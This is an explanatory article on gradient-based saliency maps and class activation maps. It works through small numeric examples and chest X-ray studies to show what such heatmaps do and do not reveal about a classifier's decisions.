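# How reliable gradient-based saliency maps are, and who uses them

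## What is a saliency map, and what is it meant to explain?

A saliency map is a heatmap over a neural network's input, usually an image, that scores how important each part of the input is to one of the network's outputs. An image classifier normally returns only a label and a probability, and the map is meant to show which parts of the image mattered to that result. Saliency maps have become popular in fields including radiology, where Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes their purpose as checking whether a diagnostic tool focuses on relevant or irrelevant parts of a scan.

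For example, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a network on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. For a new X-ray, the network returns the probability of pneumonia, and a further computation produces a heatmap of the areas most indicative of the disease. (This heatmap is a class activation map, which needs no gradients, though its best-known descendant, Grad-CAM, does use them.) In one example, from a patient with pneumonia in several parts of the lungs, the radiologist who wrote the caption says that the model correctly detects disease in the left lower and right upper lobes "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis". The heatmap only marks areas of the X-ray, and the radiologist inferred that the network detected disease there and reached its answer by doing so.

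### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers. Rajpurkar and colleagues shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 brightness values. A classifier is a function that turns these values into one number per class, called the class score, and a last step converts each score into a probability. In CheXNet, a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 2 becomes about 88%. The scores depend on weights that the network learns from examples. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) and counted 6,963,081 parameters, so nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly off the weights.

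Networks of this kind consist mostly of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. Each filter produces a grid of sums called a feature map, and the next layer takes all of the layer's feature maps as its input. The maps shrink along the way, and in this network the last ones cover the whole X-ray with 7 by 7 cells. Between layers, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a step like this, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

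The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes when each input changes slightly. For example, a network that takes only two pixels as input, *a* and *b*, might compute its score as 3 × ReLU(2*a* − *b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the ReLU receives 1.5 and the score is 4.5. Raising *a* by 0.01 increases the score by 0.06, and raising *b* by 0.01 decreases it by 0.03, so the gradient is 6 for *a* and −3 for *b*. Backpropagation finds these rates by working backward from the score and multiplying the rates of each step (here 3, then 1 for the ReLU, then 2 for *a* or −1 for *b*). One backward pass gives the rate for every pixel, however many there are.

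These rates hold only for this image and for small changes. If *a* falls to 0.2 and *b* stays the same, the ReLU receives −0.1 and returns zero. Both rates are then zero, although raising *a* back to 1 would still bring the score to 4.5.

### Explaining one prediction after the fact

Saliency maps are post hoc explanations, which means that they are computed after the model has been trained. They are also local, in that each map concerns one prediction for one input, not the model in general. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treats post hoc explanation and transparency, where people can follow the model itself, as competing ideas of what makes a model interpretable.

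Some researchers would abandon post hoc explanations wherever the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin recommends building models that people can understand from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Rudin's argument also applies best to methods that explain a model by building a second, simpler model to imitate it. It applies less well to gradients, which are exact properties of the network, and whose problems arise when people interpret them.

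Some methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. The simplest is occlusion. *Development of a Prognostic AI-Monitor for Metastatic Urothelial Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy*, a study of cancer scans, sets one patch of the scan to zero, runs the network again, and records how far the prediction moved, repeating this until the patch has covered the whole scan. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) cuts an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides many different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to imitate the network's outputs. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) calls this simple model a local surrogate. SHAP also hides different combinations of parts, and divides the prediction among the parts according to their average effect.

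Methods that hide parts of the image only need to run the model, so they work on any classifier, but they have to run it many times. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals and are usually faster. The two kinds of method also measure different things, since the effect of slightly brightening the lower lobe may not resemble the effect of removing it.

### Four conclusions a reader may draw

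Someone who sees a heatmap concentrated on the left lower lobe, next to the word "pneumonia", could conclude any of these:

- The score is sensitive to this region.
- The network used this region.
- The network used it for a good reason.
- The prediction is correct.

Each is stronger than the one above it in the sense that it needs evidence the one above does not supply. (They are not strictly nested. A network can be right for a bad reason, for instance.)

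Sensitivity is the closest to what a gradient method computes. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* interprets a positive gradient at a pixel to mean that increasing the pixel's value would increase the predicted probability of the class. This follows mathematically for a plain input gradient and a small enough change.

Saying that the model used the lower lobe means that what is there in this image helped bring the score to its present value. Sensitivity does not establish this. If a score is 5 times the brightness of a pixel and the pixel is black, the gradient is 5 but the pixel contributes nothing. A pixel can also affect the score when its gradient is zero. In the two-pixel network above, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the gradient is zero for both pixels, but the score would rise to 1.2 without *b*.

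Whether the network had a good reason depends on medicine and on where the training images came from. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861 on the pooled images from the two systems.

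That gap could have had other causes, so the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems. With equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as on the pooled images (0.739). With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the prediction. According to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, surgical staples and pen marks can also be shortcuts in other medical images, and saliency maps rarely distinguish the features that drive a prediction from those that are merely correlated with it in the data.

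A saliency map can give reason to suspect a shortcut, but it is much worse at ruling one out. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to name the hospital system, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though this does not show that the pneumonia network relied on the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 cells in the final grid were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the hospital appear in most of the picture, presumably including the lungs, so a pneumonia heatmap that highlights only the lungs does not rule out the shortcut.

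A saliency map can highlight the relevant part of an image even when the network's answer is wrong. For example, a network may respond to a real opacity in the lower lobe of a patient who does not have pneumonia. As Zech and colleagues point out, doctors diagnose pneumonia only when the X-ray finding comes with matching clinical signs, and the network receives no clinical signs. The textbook chapter gives another example, in which a network labels an octopus an eel with 70% probability. One of the maps, made by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, mostly marks the octopus.

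### A place, not a property

A reader can know which region of an image the network used without knowing what it responded to there. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares this to an estate agent who says that a price comes from the roof and the backyard without explaining how. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for different bird species usually point to the head or upper body and are almost identical, so they do not show whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part determined the classification.

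Another example in CheXNet shows a patient with a collapsed lung and a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the collapse. According to the caption, the model detects the abnormal lung. But CheXNet learned from the NIH images, and Zech and colleagues note that many of those labelled with a collapsed lung also show a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead. The tube and the collapsed lung are on the same side of the chest, so a coarse heatmap over that side doesn't show which one the model detected.

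In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues defend explanation methods in medicine but concede that when a map highlights what a doctor recognises as a kidney, nobody can be sure that the network has picked out the kidney too. They argue that this problem is limited to certain kinds of data, such as images, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. A patient's glucose level is meaningful by itself, so a method that singles it out in a health record may give a clinician enough to judge whether the output is sensible. That seems right, but it does not help radiologists, who work with images. For images, *CRAFT* (2022) and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) try to show what the network has detected by extracting recurring visual concepts from it and displaying them along with their locations.

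*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also finds no consensus on what these maps are for. It separates two questions a map might answer, "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Haze in a lung might explain why a network classified an X-ray as pneumonia rather than healthy, but it would explain much less about why the network classified it as pneumonia rather than fluid in the lungs, which can also look hazy.

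### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, which for a saliency map means how accurately it shows what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how closely the map matches what they expect to see highlighted.

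Suppose a pneumonia network relies on the metal token in the corner. A map that marks the token is faithful but implausible. A radiologist would find it absurd, but a developer would learn from it that the network has a serious fault. If the map instead marks a hazy patch in the lower lobe for the same prediction, it is plausible but unfaithful. This is more dangerous, because it gives the radiologist a reason to trust a network that ignored the patch.

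Asking experts whether a map looks right measures only plausibility. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, all from correct predictions. They gave the maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility and noted visible attention to artifacts in 9%. The ratings are good evidence that the maps match what clinicians expect, but they do not show whether the network used those regions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgement because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An odd-looking map is no easier to judge. In the textbook chapter, a network labels a photograph of a dog "greyhound", and Grad-CAM marks only the area of a book in the picture. Either the network used the book or the map is wrong, and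 inspecting the map cannot show which.

Showing that people make better decisions with saliency maps does not prove that the maps are faithful to how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. A similar system for X-rays would mark the lungs when the network was right and the shoulders when it was wrong.

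Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, since an explanation approximates the model and loses information. They suggest asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. Heatmaps have a further limitation, because reading one as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. If a network compares the left lung with the right, separate values for each lung can't express the comparison.

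## How is a map computed from the gradient at the input?

The simplest gradient map shows the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to networks that classify photographs, and many later methods try to repair one of its faults. A function of two pixels is enough to show both the faults and the repairs:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂)

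Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and *f* is the class score. Brightening either pixel raises the score until the score reaches 1, after which further brightening has no effect. A network can compute this with a single ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − 2*x*₂).

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image *I*₀:

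*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with the linear one that touches it at *I*₀ and has the same slope there. The weights *w* are the gradient at *I*₀. For instance, when the two pixels are at (0.2, 0.1), the score is 0.4 and the gradient is (1, 2), so brightening the second pixel raises the score twice as fast as brightening the first.

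A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so each pixel has three rates. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three. If the rates are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the map shows 0.7. This discards the colour that the rate belongs to and, more importantly, its sign. For the network 3 × ReLU(2*a* − *b*), the gradient of 6 for *a* and −3 for *b* would appear on the map as 6 and 3, so a reader could not tell that *b* lowers the score.

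However, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to drop the sign. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. The researchers got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found the sign informative for handwritten digits that are always white, because a positive gradient there counts in favour of the class.

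The maps give some indication of where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a program has to draw a box around the object. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object's colours, used a segmentation program to find the rest of the object, and drew the box around that. Their error rate was 46.4%, with five guesses per image, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on labels, without boxes. But the segmentation program contributed to the result, and an object's location is not necessarily what the network used to classify it.

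### Gradient times input

A black pixel can have a large gradient and still contribute nothing to the score. Multiplying each rate by the pixel's own value fixes this:

*A*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

*A*ᵢ is an attribution, the number that a method assigns to one input feature as its share in the output. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. At (0.2, 0.1), both attributions are 0.2, because the second pixel has twice the gradient but half the brightness. They add up to the score of 0.4.

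Maps made this way look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the photograph. If the photograph has an edge between black and white, the product can show an edge even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 also never appears in the map. If 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball, even when the network recognises it correctly. Which shade disappears depends on how the developer prepared the images. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, trained on images centred on zero, so 0 in their network stands for the average training image, not black.

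Neither method works under saturation, where the score has levelled off and small changes no longer affect it. With both pixels white, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ is 3, far above the limit of 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). Multiplying it by the input still gives (0, 0), even though turning both pixels black would lower the score from 1 to 0. Occlusion also fails here, because turning only one pixel black leaves the score at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of almost the same form to show that gradients and occlusion both fail in this way.

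Something similar seems to happen in trained networks. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and negative sequences contained only one of them. For a positive sequence that the network classified correctly, gradient times input missed the GATA pattern. This is one printed example, but the researchers knew which patterns the network needed to find because they had put them in the data.

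### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients on the way to the flat region. They choose a baseline *x*′, a reference input that stands for absent information, such as a black image. They then blend the baseline into the real image in a straight line and compute the gradient at every blend:

*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

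The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The integral is the average gradient over all the blends, and the factor in front of it is the pixel's value in the real image minus its value in the baseline.

For the two white pixels and a black baseline, every blend is (α, α), and the score is min(1, 3α). The gradient is (1, 2) until α reaches 1/3 and (0, 0) after that, so its average is (1/3, 2/3). Each pixel's value changes by 1 from the baseline, so the attributions are 1/3 and 2/3.

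The pixel attributions add up to 1, which is exactly the score at the image minus the score at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any network built from ordinary layers. Each small step along the line changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of the distance the pixel moves times the rate at which the score changes with that pixel. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in the score.

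Gradient times input attributions don't necessarily add up to the change in the score from a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) consider a score of ReLU(*x* − 10). At *x* = 10.01 the score is 0.01, but gradient times input assigns *x* an attribution of 10.01. At *x* = 9.99 the attribution is 0. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 assigns 0.01 at the first point and 0 at the second.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. An attribution of 2/3 is two thirds of a point of score, whereas a gradient of 2 is only a rate. Attributions can therefore be added up in groups. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a certain target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs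 for −3%. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. In one photograph, the edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A map of absolute values would have shown the whole lesion as important.

Completeness requires the attributions in this example to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how to divide that total between the two pixels. If the blend turned the first pixel white before changing the second, the first pixel would raise the score to 1 by itself and get the whole attribution, (1, 0). The opposite order gives (0, 1), and SHAP, which averages over both orders, gives (1/2, 1/2).

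Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats two pixels equally when they play the same role in the function and have the same values. They acknowledge that averages over several paths can satisfy the same conditions, and call the preference for one result over another "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that proofs of this kind single out the straight line only after fixing the class of methods. So the proof is a good reason to use Integrated Gradients, but it does not make 1/3 and 2/3 the only correct answer. Completeness by itself also guarantees little about how a model behaves on other inputs.

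### Choosing a baseline

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), with the first pixel white, the blends are (1, α) and all score 1. The gradient is therefore zero along the whole path, and the attributions are (0, 0). They are still complete, because the image and the baseline both score 1, so there is no difference to divide. If the baseline is (0.5, 0), the score starts at 0.5 and levels off a fifth of the way along. The attributions are then 0.1 and 0.4, so the second pixel gets 80% of the total instead of 67%.

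Each of these results is correct for its baseline. The attributions from a black baseline explain why the score is 1 rather than 0. Those from (1, 0) explain what the second pixel adds when the first is already white, which is nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest in their 2017 paper that users ask what they want to measure differences against. They chose black for handwritten digits, since it is the background of every image. For DNA, they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled each sequence several times and averaged the results. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret a heatmap, so it belongs in the caption.

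For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up nearly the whole score. They also want the baseline to contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was exactly zero, but with that photograph as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black partly because the resulting maps show edges more cleanly, but that is a matter of appearance and doesn't show that black is the better comparison.

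A black baseline also brings back the problem of the black ball. A black pixel in the image has the same value as the baseline, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. This could matter for X-rays, where air looks dark. A collapsed lung leaves a dark pocket of air in the chest, and the blackest pixels in that pocket would receive little or no attribution even if the network relied on them.

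### Noise and SmoothGrad

A plain gradient map of a photograph usually looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. A few pixels can have gradients so much larger than the rest that the map looks almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile.

They suspect that the speckle comes from gradients that change sharply between images that look the same. In one test, they changed a photograph in small steps into a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel changed a great deal, even compared with the largest value in the whole gradient.

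Networks built from ReLUs can behave like this because the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off. The two-pixel function has one such jump. At (0.39, 0.3) the sum is 0.99 and the gradient is (1, 2), but at (0.41, 0.3) the sum is 1.01 and the gradient is (0, 0). The two images look the same, and their scores differ by only 0.01. A real network has very many ReLUs, and training does not require its gradients to be smooth.

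SmoothGrad averages over these jumps. It adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this *n* times and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *M*(*x* + εᵢ)

*M* is the gradient map, and each εᵢ is noise drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best-looking maps came from a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With a σ of 0.1 and many copies, the two almost identical images above get signed averages of about (0.52, 1.04) and (0.48, 0.96) instead of (1, 2) and (0, 0).

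The evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They had no correct maps to compare with, so their comparison is evidence that the maps look plausible, not that they are faithful to the network. They also admit that their account of the noise is a conjecture and that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision. In that case, smoothing would remove part of the explanation.

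*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that averaging also makes the map slightly less local, since the map then describes a neighbourhood of images and not only the image itself. Some of those neighbours are impossible images. If a pixel is already white, about half of the noisy copies make it brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples, and estimates their share at up to 12.62%.

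SmoothGrad does not solve saturation. Around the two white pixels, even noise with a σ of 0.2 brings *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ below 1 in only about 4 copies in a million, so the gradient averaged over 50 copies will almost certainly be (0, 0). Combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients can address both noise and saturation, and Smilkov and colleagues found that this made the maps more coherent.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

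Another way to get a cleaner map is to change backpropagation itself. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists this and adding noise as the two main remedies. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used the oldest method of this kind, DeconvNet, to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular feature map, rather than to get a cleaner map. They kept one value in a layer, set the others to zero and ran the network in reverse, layer by layer, back to the pixels. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small window (max-pooling), they put that value back in its original position.

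Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. At a ReLU, the methods differ in when they let the backward signal (the rate computed so far) through:

- The plain gradient lets it through if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image.
- DeconvNet lets it through if the signal itself is positive.
- Guided backpropagation requires both.

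Zeiler and Fergus chose their rule because feature maps contain no negative numbers after a ReLU, and they wanted their reconstructions to contain none either. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation for networks without max-pooling. It produced recognisable images of these networks' higher layers, which DeconvNet did not, and its images are often very sharp.

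Springenberg and colleagues also state that neither method computes a true gradient. The plain rule follows from calculus, but discarding negative signals removes rates that belong in the sum, so the result no longer shows how a small change to a pixel would affect the score.

The two-pixel function shows how far off the result can be. In the version with one ReLU, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − 2*x*₂), the network subtracts the ReLU's output, so the signal that reaches the ReLU is always −1. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard this negative signal and return (0, 0) for every image. A network could compute the same scores with two ReLUs, as ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 1). The signals are then 1 and −1, and both methods keep the 1, discard the −1 and return (1, 2) for every image that is not completely black. Both networks have the same true gradient, which is (1, 2) before the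 score levels off and (0, 0) afterwards. Since DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give different results for the two networks, they must be measuring something other than the gradient.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that these methods produce a partial copy of the image. They start with a small convolutional network with random weights. For any patch of the image, the ReLUs switch on only the filters that match the patch to some degree. Adding up many such filters cancels out their differences and leaves something that looks like the patch. In the true gradient, about half of the filters count against the class and enter the sum with a minus sign, so the patch cancels out too. Guided backpropagation drops those filters, so the patch remains. With enough filters, the map approaches the image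 itself, whichever class the user chooses.

For trained networks, whose weights are not random, Nie and colleagues rely on approximations. They expect the map to recover only part of the image, mainly the edges, because the learned filters in the first layer respond to edges. Their experiments support this. Using a trained network and 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depended on the class. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby". The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the other two barely changed. This test is weaker than the class comparison because plain gradients may change sharply after tiny changes to an image anyway, whereas the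 class comparison uses the same image for both maps.

Smilkov and colleagues compared methods by eye on images with two objects, and also found guided backpropagation the worst at telling the objects apart. *Saliency Maps* reports that it fails the randomization test, which checks whether a map changes when somebody scrambles what the network has learned. A sharp outline of a dog in a guided backpropagation map is therefore poor evidence that the network used the dog.

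### What each method costs

The amount of computation needed for a map depends mainly on how many times the computer runs backpropagation. Each backward pass also needs a forward pass through the network, because the gradient depends on which ReLUs are on.

| Method | Backward passes per map | Result for two white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | 1 | (0, 0) |
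| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 20 to 300 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 | (0, 0), almost always |
| DeconvNet and guided backpropagation | 1 | (0, 0) or (1, 2), depending on how the network computes the function |

Integrated Gradients needs many passes because a computer cannot evaluate every blend, so it adds up the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check whether they have enough points by using completeness. With 20 points, the two white pixels get 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so more points are needed. With 100 points, the total is 0.99. This check catches errors in the arithmetic but not a badly chosen baseline. Combining the method with SmoothGrad multiplies the number of passes,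 so 50 noisy copies with 100 points each take 5,000 passes.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose in both of their papers, handles saturation in a single backward pass. It replaces the gradient at each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. In the version with one ReLU, the input falls from 1 to −2 and the output from 1 to 0, so this ratio is 1/3, while the gradient is 0. The attributions are 1/3 and 2/3, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

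The two methods do not always agree, and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with these two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

The two networks give equal scores for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule attributes 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second for one network, but 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only true gradients, which do not depend on how a network computes its function.

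## How do class activation maps and Grad-CAM work?

The methods so far carry the gradient back to the pixels. A class activation map (CAM) is instead computed from a late layer of the network, usually the last convolutional one, by adding up that layer's feature maps, each weighted by its importance to the class. The map is coarse but usually differs clearly from class to class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) includes a photograph of a domed building for which the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part.

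### Class activation maps

Zhou and colleagues use networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its average, so 1,024 feature maps become 1,024 numbers. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class and adds up the products:

*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × average(*A*ₖ)

*S* is the class score, *A*ₖ is the *k*-th feature map, and *w*ₖ is its weight for the class. (Most networks also add a constant, called the bias. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy.) The order of the two steps makes no difference, so the score would be the same if the network first added up the weighted feature maps and then took the average:

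*S* = average(Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ)

The sum inside the brackets is the class activation map. For example, suppose that the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and that their weights for the class are 1 and 2:

| Cell | First feature map | Second feature map | CAM (1 × first + 2 × second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 4 |
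| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The network uses only the two averages, which give a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The class activation map also averages 2. Each bright corner therefore accounts for half of the score, although the second feature map's value is only half as large as the first's.

Class activation mapping works only if the network computes the score from the last feature maps using just pooling and one linear layer. Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG end in several fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with pooling and trained the networks further, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. Many later networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, already end in pooling and one linear layer. CheXNet is a DenseNet, so its developers could compute class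 activation maps without changing it.

On the ImageNet localisation contest, the best of these networks had an error rate of 42.9% with five guesses per image, compared with 46.4% for the plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A more elaborate way of choosing the boxes lowered the error rate to 37.1%.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extend the method to networks that don't end in pooling. Such a network has no single weight that connects a feature map to a class, so they use the gradient to compute one:

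1. Run the network on the image and choose a class score, before its conversion to a probability.
2. Run backpropagation from that score to the chosen layer. This gives a rate for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the rates within each feature map to get its weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero, using a ReLU.
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and lay it over the image as a heatmap.

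In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

αₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) and *L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × *A*ₖ)

where *Z* is the number of cells in a feature map, (*i*, *j*) is the position of a cell, and the first sum runs over all cells.

In the example above, raising any cell of the first feature map by 1 raises that map's average, and so the score, by 1/4. In the second feature map, whose weight is 2, the same change raises the score by 1/2. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 0.25 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 2, and the map has a 1 in each bright corner instead of a 4. In any network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is *w*ₖ/*Z* in every cell, so averaging it changes nothing, and before the ReLU Grad-CAM equals CAM divided by *Z*. This constant disappears when software rescales the map for display. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph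 classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked this on eight chest X-rays. After they corrected for the constant, the two maps differed by at most 0.0000153, while the highest value was 31.25.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and no retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on the localisation contest with an unmodified VGG network. With five guesses, its error rate was 46.4%, against 45.1% for CAM on the version Zhou and colleagues had altered. With one guess, Grad-CAM's error rate was slightly lower (56.5% against 57.2%), and the unmodified network also classified about 3% more of the images correctly.

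Grad-CAM can also be used for outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to networks that write captions for pictures or answer questions about them. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" marked the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" marked its cap, and the map for "yellow and red" marked all of it.

### Why the map is not a second opinion

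Suppose a doctor sees a pneumonia probability of 88% next to a heatmap with a bright patch over the lower lobe. If the network ends in pooling and one linear layer, the average of the full map is the class score, apart from the bias. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a "spatial rearrangement" of evidence that the score already summarises, and conclude that it is not an independent measurement of the decision. If the network mistakes a harmless shadow for pneumonia, that mistake produces both the high probability and the bright patch.

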